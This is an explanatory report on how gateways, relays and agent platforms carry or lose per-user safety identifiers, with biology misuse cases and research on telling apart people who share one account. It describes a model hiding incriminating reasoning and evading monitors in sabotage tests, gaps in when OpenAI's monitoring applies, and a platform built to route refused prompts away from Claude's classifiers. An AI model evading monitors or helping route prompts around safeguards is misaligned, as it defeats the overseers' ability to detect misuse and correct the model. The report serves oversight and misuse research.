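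Two apps that both use Vercel could send the same string for the same user, but only if they hash the same address in the same way. If either app follows good practice and mixes a secret into the hash, the strings will not match.

Many requests also pass through more than one intermediary. For example, a company's internal gateway may send staff requests to an agent platform, which sends them to a public gateway. If the internal gateway gives 500 employees one shared identifier, neither the later intermediaries nor the provider can tell them apart. If the public gateway drops the identifier field, the provider doesn't receive it, even if the first two intermediaries filled it in carefully. Any intermediary can lose this information, and the provider sees only the final request, so it usually can't tell which one did.

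A fault in Vercel's gateway shows how this can happen without bad intent. *AI Gateway*, a bug report on Vercel's community forum, describes tests from August 1, 2026, by a developer who had given Vercel their own OpenAI key. When a request arrived in Anthropic's format, Vercel copied `metadata.user_id` into OpenAI's `safety_identifier`. Anthropic allows 512 characters in that field, but OpenAI accepted a 64-character identifier on the developer's key and returned an error for a 65-character one. After the error, Vercel quietly retried the request under its own credential and billed the developer for the result.

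Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fills this field with a device ID, an account ID and a session ID, about 158 characters in total. Every request it sent to OpenAI through this route would therefore have failed on the developer's key. An identifier meant to separate users had caused traffic to move from a customer's own key to Vercel's shared pool. The bug report does not record which identifier, if any, was sent with the second attempt.

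The developer suggested that Vercel shorten the value or hash it, but neither would give a stable identifier for the account. The first 64 characters of Claude Code's string contain the whole device ID and none of the account ID, so if Vercel cut the string there, a person with two computers would appear as two users. A hash of the whole string would change with every session because the string includes the session ID. To identify the account consistently, the gateway would have to know the string's format and extract the account ID. Vercel now states the 64-character limit, but it describes shortening long values only for requests in OpenAI's chat format.

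Some gateways can supply the user ID themselves instead of relying on the app. Cloudflare lets a company require its staff to log in before they use the gateway, which then attaches the verified user ID to the request. Because the app doesn't supply this ID, it can't alter it. Cloudflare offers this to help the company manage its own users, and a provider would benefit only if the ID, or a hash of it, reached the provider.

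### Privacy and the need to link accounts

One good reason to keep names out of the identifier is that people ask AI models about illnesses, debts and divorces. If a provider stored those questions next to email addresses, a thief or a curious employee could see who asked them. Some intermediaries go further and treat telling users apart as a harm in itself. According to *Do any of these providers see my prompts?*, DuckDuckGo removes network addresses and other personal metadata so that prompts appear to come from DuckDuckGo and not from individual users.

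Hashing does little to hinder an investigation when one honest intermediary is involved. The provider can report that 7c1e is misusing the model, and the app can look up which account produced 7c1e without the provider needing the name. Each extra company in the chain slows the lookup. With OpenRouter's scheme, someone also has to match the provider's hashed identity to the developer's original value, and OpenRouter's guide doesn't describe how.

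Hashing hinders investigators far more across intermediaries than within one. If an app bans Ana and she moves to another, the provider has no common value linking her two accounts. If every platform filled in Anthropic's email-hash field in the same way, Anthropic could recognise her wherever she used the same address. But it could also connect a student's homework questions with what she asked a health app, and check the hashes against any list of addresses it held. Ana could avoid recognition by opening a new email account, so the system would track ordinary people, who rarely change their address, better than it tracked determined abusers.

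Separate hashes for each app therefore seem the better default for general use. A hash shared across apps is easier to justify when a person asks for a model's riskier abilities, such as the cyber work covered by Anthropic's trust grants, because that person already expects an identity check.

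## Agent platforms: when requests, conversations, agents and people do not match

A per-user identifier fits a chat app well, because one person types a question and reads the answer. On an agent platform, one instruction may set off hundreds of requests from a dozen agents. One agent may also serve a whole department, or run on a schedule that someone set months earlier. OpenAI now runs a safety system for this kind of traffic that acts on conversations instead of people.

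### What misalignment monitoring looks for

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions properly when a mistake could do real damage, such as when the agent reads or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. OpenAI introduced the system with its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. If a user asks an agent to clear out test records and it starts deleting live ones, the monitor should detect this from the model's reasoning and actions, and it can stop the conversation.

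The check runs without pausing the agent, so the records may be gone before the conversation stops. A flag means only that somebody should review what the agent did. It doesn't establish that the user broke a rule, or even that the agent made a mistake. In ChatGPT, the user can sometimes read the findings and let the agent continue, but a conversation stopped in OpenAI's API cannot resume.

The monitor depends partly on reasoning that the model could disguise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks. Those tests don't show that Astra does this unprompted. Even if it disguised its reasoning, a database deletion would still appear among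 its actions.

### Coverage depends on how the app keeps a conversation going

To stop a conversation, OpenAI has to recognise the next request as part of it. Three features of its Responses API make this possible. Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning into later requests, a WebSocket keeps one connection open for many messages, and compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. If an app uses any of these, OpenAI can monitor the conversation and stop it from continuing. For other apps on the Responses API, OpenAI monitors the requests and can send alerts, but doesn't stop the agent automatically. The system doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API, where other safety checks still apply.

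In its help centre, OpenAI says more narrowly that the system monitors Responses API requests only when they use one of the three features. A developer whose app uses none of these features can't be sure whether to expect alerts.

The monitoring gap in Chat Completions is limited, because an agent without tools can't delete anything by itself and Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which still listed the monitoring in late November 2026. A developer could still have Astra write commands as plain text through Chat Completions and run them with separate software, and this monitor would miss them. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna can call functions through Chat Completions if the developer turns its reasoning off, and OpenAI's help centre lists only Astra models as covered by the monitoring.

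OpenAI doesn't explain how it recognises a continuing conversation, but it presumably relies on the open connection or on data its own systems produced earlier. That would make the link harder to fabricate than a safety identifier, which the intermediary writes. An intermediary could avoid the link by using none of the three features, but it would lose tools that help long-running agents. The link also ends with the conversation and doesn't show who started it.

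OpenAI's alerts include IDs for the request and the response but have no field for a safety identifier, a person or an agent, so the operator can find the person only if it has recorded who was behind each request. If an employee runs OpenAI's Codex with an API key, the alert goes to the API project, but if the same employee signs in to Codex with a company ChatGPT account, it goes to the company's workspace. A company that sets up alerts for only the project or only the workspace will miss alerts about some of that employee's agents.

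### Three employees, twelve agents and one key

Suppose a company builds an internal tool on one OpenAI key for three employees, Maya, Jonas and Priya. One Tuesday, the tool runs 12 agents:

- Maya asks a main agent to update the billing software, and it starts six subagents to work on parts of the job in parallel.
- Jonas runs two agents in separate conversations.
- Priya runs one agent.
- One agent in the team's chat channel answers all three employees in a single long thread.
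- One agent runs a cleanup job that Priya scheduled months ago, which starts a new conversation every night.

If Maya's subagents count as part of the conversation that started them, there are six conversations that day.

Jonas asks one agent to find a weakness in a competitor's login page and the other to write a program that exploits it. Meanwhile, one of Maya's subagents deletes customer invoices that it has mistaken for test data. The table compares three kinds of identifier the tool could send.

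| Identifier | Values that day | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | 3, plus one if the cleanup job has its own | Both halves of Jonas's project come from one person | Which of Maya's seven agents deleted the invoices |
| Per agent | 12 | Which subagent deleted the invoices | That one person directs both of Jonas's agents, and who asked the channel agent for what |
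| Per conversation | 6 | The deletion, together with Maya's original instruction | The link between Jonas's two conversations, and who wrote each message in the shared thread |

With the channel agent, one person's message can be attributed to another even if a careful operator has the tool label each request with the person who just asked a question. Suppose Jonas writes a harmful message on Monday and Priya asks a question in the same thread on Tuesday. If the tool resends the thread with each request, Jonas's message reaches OpenAI again under Priya's identifier, and a classifier that reads the whole request could count it against her.

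No user is present when the cleanup job runs. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers for products "where individual users interact with a model", which doesn't settle what to send for a scheduled job. If the tool sends Priya's identifier, a fault at night may count against her. If the job has its own identifier, it looks to OpenAI like a user who works only at night. The second choice is more accurate, provided OpenAI knows that the identifier belongs to a job. *Map identities to Virtual Keys*, from the gateway software LiteLLM, similarly advises administrators to use one kind of identifier for a person and another for an automated workload. It also warns that an ID shared by a whole application can't distinguish its users.

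Ideally, the tool would send all three identifiers in separate fields, because combining them in the one safety identifier would turn it into a rotated identifier.

### How coding tools label their agents

Claude Code comes fairly close to sending separate fields. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists a header for the session, another for the subagent that made the request, and, when one subagent has started another, a third for the agent that started it. Recent versions can also send a prompt ID, a random value shared by all requests serving one user instruction. If Maya had used Claude Code, the prompt ID would have linked the work of all seven agents to a single instruction.

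Anthropic warns gateway operators not to treat the agent ID as a user identifier, because it identifies "an agent, not a person or a device". Claude Code generates a new ID each time it starts a subagent. Gateways don't have to forward any of these headers, and Claude Code omits the prompt ID by default when it connects through a gateway. Anthropic is therefore less likely to receive this information when a gateway pools several developers' traffic, which is when it would help most.

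Companies also define a session differently. According to NVIDIA's *Session IDs*, the company's Dynamo software for running AI models treats each agent's chain of work as a session, so Maya's billing job would count as seven linked sessions. Coder, which makes software for managing development environments, groups a chat and its subagents into one session in its gateway. A rule that caps suspicious requests per session would be much looser under NVIDIA's definition.

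Claude Code puts a combined device, account and session value in Anthropic's user field, which can cause a more serious confusion. LLM Gateway, another forwarding service, extracts the session ID from this value and uses it to identify the session. LiteLLM's older tracking system treats the whole value as a customer ID. According to LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, every session then appears as a new customer with its own copy of any default budget. If that budget is $50, a developer who opens 20 sessions can spend $1,000. If a provider kept misuse records this way, an abuser would get a clean record with every new session.

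LiteLLM lets operators correct this with a customer header, which takes priority over the value in the user field. Its newer system accepts an organisation and a member ID in separate headers and also tracks teams, all under one application key. But LiteLLM's *Customer Management* warns that once an installation reaches the free version's limits, a request from a new customer can succeed without LiteLLM tracking that customer, so the app could keep working while the operator's list of users is incomplete.

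### Where a company gateway loses the developer's name

Companies can tell their own staff apart even when the provider sees only one key. Anthropic's *Roll out an LLM gateway for your organization* recommends giving each developer a separate gateway key, so that the company can attribute usage to individuals and remove one person's access without affecting anyone else.

That information can be lost when agents make the calls. Coder does not preserve which developer started each chat when requests from Coder Agents, its own agent product, pass through its gateway. It advises administrators to use a token for a dedicated service account, an account for software. With an administrator's personal token, every chat would appear to come from that administrator.

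Coder Agents includes the IDs of the chat's owner, the subchat and the workspace in its request headers, but Coder says its gateway doesn't yet use them. An investigator relying on the gateway's records could reconstruct everything that happened in a chat and still need another source to learn who started it.

Coder can also forward the logged-in user's ID and username to the provider, but this setting is off by default. For Coder Agents, the logged-in user would presumably be the service account, so turning the setting on would label everyone's agents with the same ID. By default, Coder sends this information in its own header rather than in OpenAI's safety identifier field, so a company could turn on forwarding and still not get per-user enforcement from OpenAI.

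### A harmful order or a misbehaving agent

Suppose an agent in the three-person company copies the whole customer table and uploads it to an outside server. Jonas may have told it to, intending to sell the data. Or Maya may have asked for a backup, and the agent may have chosen the wrong destination. In both cases, the agent takes the same actions under the same key.

To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know what the person asked for, which may not appear in a subagent's requests because a subagent gets its instructions from another agent. If Maya's main agent wrongly tells a subagent to upload the table, the subagent's part of the record looks as if it obeyed a harmful user. The reviewer has to trace the instruction back to the last message a human wrote, and parent-agent or prompt IDs make that much easier.

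An agent's instructions may also come from an outsider. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The agent then acts against its user's wishes, so blocking that user would punish the victim.

When a user directs an agent to do harm, the sanction should apply to that person. Ending the conversation achieves little because Jonas can start a new one within seconds. Under its cyber rules, OpenAI can suspend Jonas without cutting off Maya and Priya only if the company sends safety identifiers.

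When an agent misbehaves without its user's knowledge, stopping the conversation is better than blocking the subagent or the user, provided that this also stops the conversation's other subagents. If the platform blocks only the subagent, the main agent may start another with the same faulty instructions. Blocking Maya would end her other work and leave the fault in place for the next employee who gives a similar instruction.

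If OpenAI stops Tuesday's conversation, the scheduled cleanup job will start a new one on Wednesday and may make the same mistake. OpenAI tells developers not to retry a blocked workflow automatically, but a scheduler that ignores the error will do almost exactly that. To prevent that, someone at the company has to switch off the schedule or correct the job's instructions.

When the evidence doesn't show whether the person or the agent is at fault, it seems better to stop the conversation first and look for a pattern before acting against the person. If OpenAI mistakes Jonas's misuse for a misbehaving agent, Jonas loses one conversation and may learn what triggers the monitor. But if it mistakes the agent's fault for Maya's misuse, she may lose access over something she never asked for. Similar uploads by several different agents working for Jonas would suggest that Jonas is responsible,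 while similar uploads by the channel agent for all three employees would suggest a problem with how the company set up that agent. OpenAI needs stable identifiers for both the person and the agent to find either pattern.

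## Two biology cases in which one account hid many researchers

A vaccine researcher and someone working on a weapon may word a request about a dangerous virus the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology cases from a review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. In two of them, investigators started with a single grant application and found an intermediary with many people behind it.

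Anthropic argues that sophisticated users make each request look harmless, so the warning signs appear only when a reviewer reads the requests together and in context. To do that, the reviewer must know which requests belong together.

### The orthopoxvirus relay

One account was used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. The work was to take place at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. Claude Opus 5 helped with everything from the central hypothesis to the statistical plans. Anthropic's classifiers had not blocked the application, because the research focused on weakening a virus and had obvious legitimate uses. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the application.

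The account also looked suspicious because someone had created it shortly before use with a randomly generated email address, and it connected through US infrastructure that hid where the traffic came from. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies (servers that pass on other people's internet traffic) that it had already linked to a banned account farm.

The account turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The grant application was one customer's work and took about an hour.

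The proxies connect the operator to a banned operation, but they don't indicate how many customers it had. Message volume is a better clue. In another of the five cases, a single researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, far fewer per day than the relay. But one person running a team of agents can produce tens of thousands, so volume alone doesn't prove an account is shared. Anthropic probably relied on what the messages were about, but it hasn't published its method for separating the customers.

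Anthropic says it banned the accounts in all five cases, but it doesn't describe the ban on the relay or what the relay's customers did next. Banning the relay's account would cut off every customer at once, including any who were only translating a letter or fixing a website. The researcher who wanted the grant application had no account in their own name for Anthropic to ban, so they would lose one supplier but could buy access from another relay the same afternoon.

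### Why a profile of the account would describe nobody

Suppose the relay had 13 customers who exchanged 40,000 messages in five days, and that the hour of grant writing took 60 of them. The virology would make up 0.15 per cent of the account's traffic. A profile based on averages would show one person who works around the clock in a dozen unrelated fields and has almost no interest in viruses.

Reading the messages closely could produce a worse mistake. Suppose one of the other customers was comparing prices for laboratory freezers and another was asking how to fill in customs forms. A reviewer who took all this for one person's work would think someone was equipping a virus laboratory and trying to get goods across a border, when in fact a scientist, a hospital buyer and a small exporter happened to use the same reseller.

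The opposite mistake is also possible. A person could split a worrying project among several relays, so that each relay's account contained only a fragment of it, mixed in with strangers' requests.

An accurate per-user identifier would have put the 60 messages under one string and the messages about freezers and customs forms under others. Anthropic doesn't mention such identifiers in either case.

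### The life-science platform

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. It described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated because the combination of subject and institution worried it.

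The investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, and they worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent their traffic through US infrastructure to get around the regional block and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content.

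The platform's developers were less careful about their own work, building the software with Claude through grey-market resellers and fake accounts that did not have zero data retention. They described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned about the dozens of researchers, but it probably learned much of this from the developers' own conversations. If so, Anthropic discovered the sharing without having to sort the researchers' messages by author.

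The developers had also built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model if Claude was likely to refuse them. Claude's record would therefore tend to lack the researchers' most sensitive questions, which made it misleading even before anyone tried to tell the researchers apart.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform again from consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The researchers kept reaching Claude through partners that had zero data retention. The bans therefore interrupted the platform's developers much more than its users.

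Anthropic doesn't say why it didn't cut off the researchers at those partners. One plausible reason is that the researchers' requests arrived under the partners' credentials, mixed with other customers' requests, so Anthropic would have had to identify the researchers or block everyone.

After the ban, the developer changed the software to send biology prompts to more permissive models. A test for the new version submitted prompts that Claude would normally reject, and failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. If the change worked, Anthropic's classifiers would have flagged fewer of the platform's requests, and its users' behaviour could have appeared to improve.

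The chikungunya project also continued. Claude helped edit its research outputs, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. Anthropic infers from these documents that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. The edited text alone would have given a classifier little basis for linking it to the project whose application was blocked earlier.

### What zero data retention hid

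According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on the rules for its strongest models, real-time classifiers still check traffic under zero data retention. But when one suspicious application leads investigators to a platform with dozens of users, they can't read the earlier requests that seemed harmless at the time.

Anthropic could report more about the relay's users than about the platform's. For the relay, it identified one customer's hour of work, named the model and listed what Claude had drafted. For the platform, it describes the chikungunya project and the developers' activities, but says almost nothing about the other researchers' work. Anthropic may have chosen to leave out some details, but missing records are also a likely explanation.

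Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would not have closed this gap, because it covers only the Fable and Mythos models and none of the biology cases involved those models. The relay's customer used Opus 5, which also answers when Fable 5's classifiers reject a biology question. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable in biology and therefore less useful to someone planning harm. But an eligible customer can use Opus 5 with zero data retention, so another platform could hide its users in the same way.

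Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic sends any flags to the customer, so the developer of the life-science platform could use them to improve the test that kept suspicious prompts away from Claude. Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude offer zero data retention on Fable models to their own eligible business customers. The checks on those customers are very important because the platform's researchers reached Claude through partners of this general kind.

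### How much the cases can establish

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical of misuse. It didn't name the institutions, countries or research techniques, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. Outsiders therefore can't check how it grouped the messages or whether it understood the research correctly.

It also gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how often its method treats two customers as one or splits one customer into two. "More than a dozen" could be an undercount if some of the relay's customers did similar work. The platform's users would probably be harder to count from their messages than the relay's customers, because dozens of virologists ask about many of the same things.

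Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could have had harmful uses. The count suggests that Anthropic can at least roughly group requests by project, but the company doesn't report how many accounts it searched or how it separated projects.

The scientists' intentions are unknown, and Anthropic does not assert that they meant harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying that it doesn't know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, described the people involved as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers",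 but the published evidence doesn't support a description that definite.

Some scientists thought Anthropic had already been too dramatic. The virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. He may well be right, but the evidence that the relay and the platform concealed their users doesn't depend on what the research was for.

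### Verified users and stored data

Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires evidence about the account and institution behind a request, as well as some stored data. Verification can establish who opened an account, but later traffic is needed to show whether other people have started using it. For example, under Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a laboratory can add the lab's researchers to a subscription after going through verification. If one of them shares a login with a colleague elsewhere, two people are again using one account, this time under a verified name.

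Many businesses object to the storage. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described Anthropic as backing away from its policy after such complaints. The retreat was partial, because storage is still the default and the exception for eligible customers' internal applications is temporary. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon Bedrock customers must explicitly agree to share data with the model's provider before they can use certain models.

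Anthropic notes that researchers disclose secrets while using Claude, and suggests that early knowledge of their work could inform government policy or, in the most extreme cases, law enforcement. A laboratory with unpublished results might also not want an AI company to read its plans for these purposes, even if it has done nothing wrong.

Strict safeguards also keep legitimate researchers out. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. It has since opened a verification programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive safeguards on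 its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some beneficial research. *Life science research special access program* lists biosafety and security controls among the things OpenAI considers. A large university can document those controls much more easily than a small laboratory.

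No law requires every provider to make such checks. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily. The life-science platform had already found a competitor's model for the questions Claude refused, so if one company makes its checks stricter, users may just take those questions to another.

Verification also doesn't help scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, however harmless their work. They still have a reason to pay a relay, and their ordinary requests make it harder to find the few that deserve attention.

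## Experiments on separating people who share one account

Anthropic worked out that the orthopoxvirus relay had more than a dozen customers, but it hasn't published its method. Researchers have tried to tell users apart on shared film and music accounts, on family computers and, more recently, in conversations with AI models. Their results give a rough idea of how well a provider can do this when traffic carries no per-user identifiers.

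The provider would first link requests that belong to one conversation, which is by far the easier part, and then group the conversations that seem to come from one person.

### Linking requests into conversations

With many APIs, the app resends the whole conversation each time the user adds a message. Suppose a student asks why salt melts ice, and then whether sugar would work too. The first request contains the app's standing instructions and the question about salt. The second begins with a complete copy of the first, followed by the model's answer and the question about sugar.

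A provider can find these copies without comparing every request with every other. It hashes each request together with the answer it returned, and stores the hash. When a new request arrives, the provider hashes everything before the newest message and looks for a match among the stored hashes. A match means the new request continues the earlier conversation.

The hash has to include the answer because a whole class may open with the same question from the same worksheet. The model usually words its answer a little differently each time, so the question and answer together normally match only one conversation. The link is also hard to fake because the provider's own model wrote the answer.

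Exact matching fails if the app drops old messages, replaces them with a summary, or puts the current time in its instructions. The provider can look for long shared passages instead, but it may then link two people who pasted in the same document. If a user goes back and edits a question, the conversation splits into two branches with a common beginning. A single sentence sent for translation and the first request from a new subagent have no history to match.

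In the earlier example, 2,000 people each send 20 requests a day through one key. If each conversation had five requests, linking would turn the 40,000 requests into 8,000 conversations. Each person would still appear as four separate conversations, since the repeated history doesn't connect them.

### Grouping conversations by person

The provider can connect those four conversations only if the user's habits carry over from one to the next. It also needs the text itself, whereas stored hashes are enough to link requests.

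| Signal | Helps when | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Language | One user writes in Finnish and the rest in English | Nearly everyone writes in the same language |
| Writing style | Someone never uses capitals and always misspells the same word | Software writes the prompts |
| Subject | Someone asks about the same rare enzyme all week | A whole class has the same homework |
| Active hours | Someone works only late in the evening | Many users keep the same office hours |
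| Recurring files or projects | The same odd file name keeps appearing | Colleagues work on the same files |

Software can combine some of these signals by turning each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and grouping conversations with similar embeddings.

Pairwise precision and pairwise recall measure how good the groups are. Precision is the share of pairs the software placed together that really come from one person. Recall is the share of pairs from one person that the software placed together.

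Suppose that user A has three conversations, B has two and C has one, and the software groups them as {A, A, A, B}, {B} and {C}. The first group contains six pairs of conversations. Three match A's conversations with each other and three wrongly match A's with B's, so precision is 3/6. There are four true pairs, three of A's and one of B's. The software found only A's three, so recall is 3/4.

If A is an abuser and the provider blocks the first group, it also blocks B. If B is the abuser, half of the evidence against B is in A's group and the other half seems to come from a new user.

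Studies of authorship often use a related measure called BCubed, which calculates precision and recall for each conversation and then averages them. PAN's *Authorship Clustering 2016*, a contest in grouping texts by author, scored entries by the BCubed F-score, which combines the two averages into one number. The example above scores 0.79, even though its grouping would block an innocent person. BCubed counts every conversation as correctly grouped with itself, so software that left all six conversations separate would still score 0.67. A BCubed score therefore means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

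PAN also asked entrants to rank the links between documents by confidence. A provider could use such a ranking to act on only the strongest links.

### Shared film, music and search accounts

Recommendation services studied this problem first, because suggestions based on a couple's combined tastes may suit neither of them. In *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012), Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues tried to split shared accounts using only film ratings. Their most successful method for spotting shared accounts begins by dividing an account's films at random between two imaginary people. It then works out a taste profile for each person, assigns each film to the person whose profile better predicts its rating, and repeats these two steps.

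The researchers tested the method on 272 real two-person households, whose film ratings they merged, and on 300 artificial accounts that each combined two Netflix users. Given one shared account and one single-user account, the method would pick out the shared one about 77 per cent of the time for the households and 98 per cent for the Netflix pairs. It divided the films between the two people clearly better than chance in 41 per cent of the households and 88 per cent of the Netflix pairs.

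One likely reason for the gap is that the Netflix pairs were strangers, while people who live together often like the same films. The method did worst when people had similar tastes. The Netflix test may also have been too easy, because the researchers built the pairs from accounts that their own methods had already classed as single-user. A relay's customers are probably more like the Netflix strangers, and a company's employees more like a household.

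When people are active can be a better clue to who they are than their taste. Bento, Fawaz and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying Users From Their Rating Patterns*, used data from the same households, but gave their software labelled examples of each member's past ratings. It misidentified the person behind a new rating 37 per cent of the time using taste, 11.5 per cent using only the day of the week, and 4 per cent using everything together. Random guessing would have been wrong about half the time, because the software was choosing between only two, three or four known people. Timing would probably help less on a key with 2,000 users, since hundreds of them may be active every Tuesday evening.

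The times at which a computer is used can also indicate whether people share it. White, Hassan and colleagues (2014) studied web searches by 3.8 million people on 1.7 million US computers in *From Devices to People*, using data from software that asked users to indicate who was searching. More than one person had searched on 56.5 per cent of the computers. Searches were spread more evenly over the day and the week on computers with more users. A provider could treat an even spread as a hint that several people use a supposedly personal account, although one person's agents working through the night would produce a similar pattern.

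A harder problem is that the provider doesn't know how many people to look for. In *Identifying Users behind Shared Accounts in Online Streaming Services* (2018), Jiang, Li and colleagues grouped listening sessions by their songs, artists and albums. They used 88,399 real accounts from the music service KKBOX and 370 accounts they built from Last.fm listeners' histories. They scored the groups from 0 (unrelated to who was listening) to 1 (a perfect match). When the software was given the number of users, it scored 0.43 on KKBOX and 0.61 on Last.fm. When it had to estimate the number, using a different grouping algorithm, the scores fell to 0.24 and 0.34.

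The researchers had no record of who was listening on KKBOX, so they treated each device as a person. They counted almost four "users" per account, but someone with a phone and a laptop counted as two, and a couple sharing one tablet counted as one. The software may therefore have been better or worse at separating people than its score suggests.

Zhang and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they applied their method to 54,390 real Netflix accounts. A standard statistical rule classified 17,558 of them as shared, while a stricter rule classified only 4,072 that way. The researchers could not check which count was closer to the true number.

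### Recognising people by their prompts

A prompt usually contains far less evidence about who wrote it than a long history of film ratings does. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 users in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Half of the prompts were shorter than about 98 characters. After training on 16 prompts per person, the best system identified the author of a new prompt from roughly 830 candidates 64.2 per cent of the time.

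Word choice was the most useful clue. Simple measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, identified only 25 per cent of authors, because the same person writes differently when asking for code than when asking for a fact.

The systems were much worse at detecting that a prompt came from a stranger. One, set to accept only 1 per cent of strangers, rejected more than 80 per cent of the people it should have recognised. This matters for a relay because the provider doesn't have a list of the relay's customers to choose from.

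In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) ran the test that most closely resembles a pooled key. They imagined a proxy that removes names, network addresses and timing before passing prompts to a provider. Their software had to group the conversations by author without knowing how many authors there were.

The experiments used two collections: SWE-Chat, with about 4,000 conversations between 146 developers and coding agents, and about 172,500 WildChat conversations from 25,357 users. The software was tuned on the oldest three quarters of each collection and tested on the newest quarter. The best methods reached BCubed F-scores of about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat. Simple baselines, such as putting every conversation in its own group, scored between 0.1 and 0.3.

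The software clearly found real patterns, but these scores are too low to justify blocking people based on the groups alone. The groups could still help a reviewer decide which conversations to read together.

Pham and colleagues also tried to match new conversations to people whose earlier conversations the provider knew. They set the software to mistake no more than 10 per cent of newcomers for known users. It correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of returning developers, but for only about 10 per cent of returning WildChat users. The developer result comes from only about 30 people.

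Each developer had more conversations, which gave the software more to learn from. The developers probably also returned to the same projects. If so, the software was partly recognising projects, and it might merge two colleagues who work on the same code. Embeddings did better than patterns of letters for the developers, but the two methods did about equally well on WildChat, perhaps because programmers can be told apart by subject, while people who ask about many subjects have to be told apart by wording.

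Language models can also judge from the text whether two authors are the same person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, split the comment histories of Reddit users into two profiles separated by a year. A language model summarised each profile, embeddings produced a shortlist of 15 possible matches, and the same model chose among them. The system then ranked the chosen matches by how convincing they were. With 10,000 candidates, it matched about a third of users at 99 per cent precision. An older method that used only the list of forums each person posted in matched almost nobody at that precision.

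Those profiles contained far more text than most API users produce in a day, and every person in the test had a match. When Pham and colleagues had language models re-examine their best matches, early results showed no improvement. The gains on Reddit may therefore not carry over to short prompts.

### How well this would work on a pooled key

None of these studies tested the complete traffic of a real intermediary's key. WildChat comes nearest, because people's chats passed through a shared interface to OpenAI's API. Pham and colleagues describe their work as the first study of how well a provider can re-identify the people who wrote anonymised prompts, but they first removed system prompts, file paths and web addresses from SWE-Chat. They also removed conversations from WildChat that appeared in nearly identical form under several users, most of which came from bots. Removing file paths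 made the task harder than it would be on a real key, while removing system prompts and bots made it easier.

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions an app adds to its users' requests. If a school's app has a 1,500-word system prompt and a student's question is 50 words, about 97 per cent of the text is identical for every student. Software that compares whole requests will classify the entire school as one person. The provider can fix this by removing the text that all the app's requests share before comparing them.

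On a gateway's key, the same instructions are useful because they show which app sent a request. Even the users' own words can show this to some extent. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that a classifier using only what the users wrote identified which of three chat collections a conversation came from about 72 per cent of the time, compared with a third for guessing. A provider that tests its software on several apps at once may therefore mistake recognising apps for recognising people.

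Rewriting a prompt with software removes much of the user's style. When Patel and colleagues had software paraphrase the prompts, the share of authors their system named correctly fell from 64.2 to 42.9 per cent. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting made little difference to how many users they could match, but they counted a user as matched if even one conversation identified that person. Rewriting also leaves the prompt's topic unchanged. An agent's instructions to a subagent may be even harder to attribute to a user, because a model wrote them from the start and they may contain none of the user's own words.

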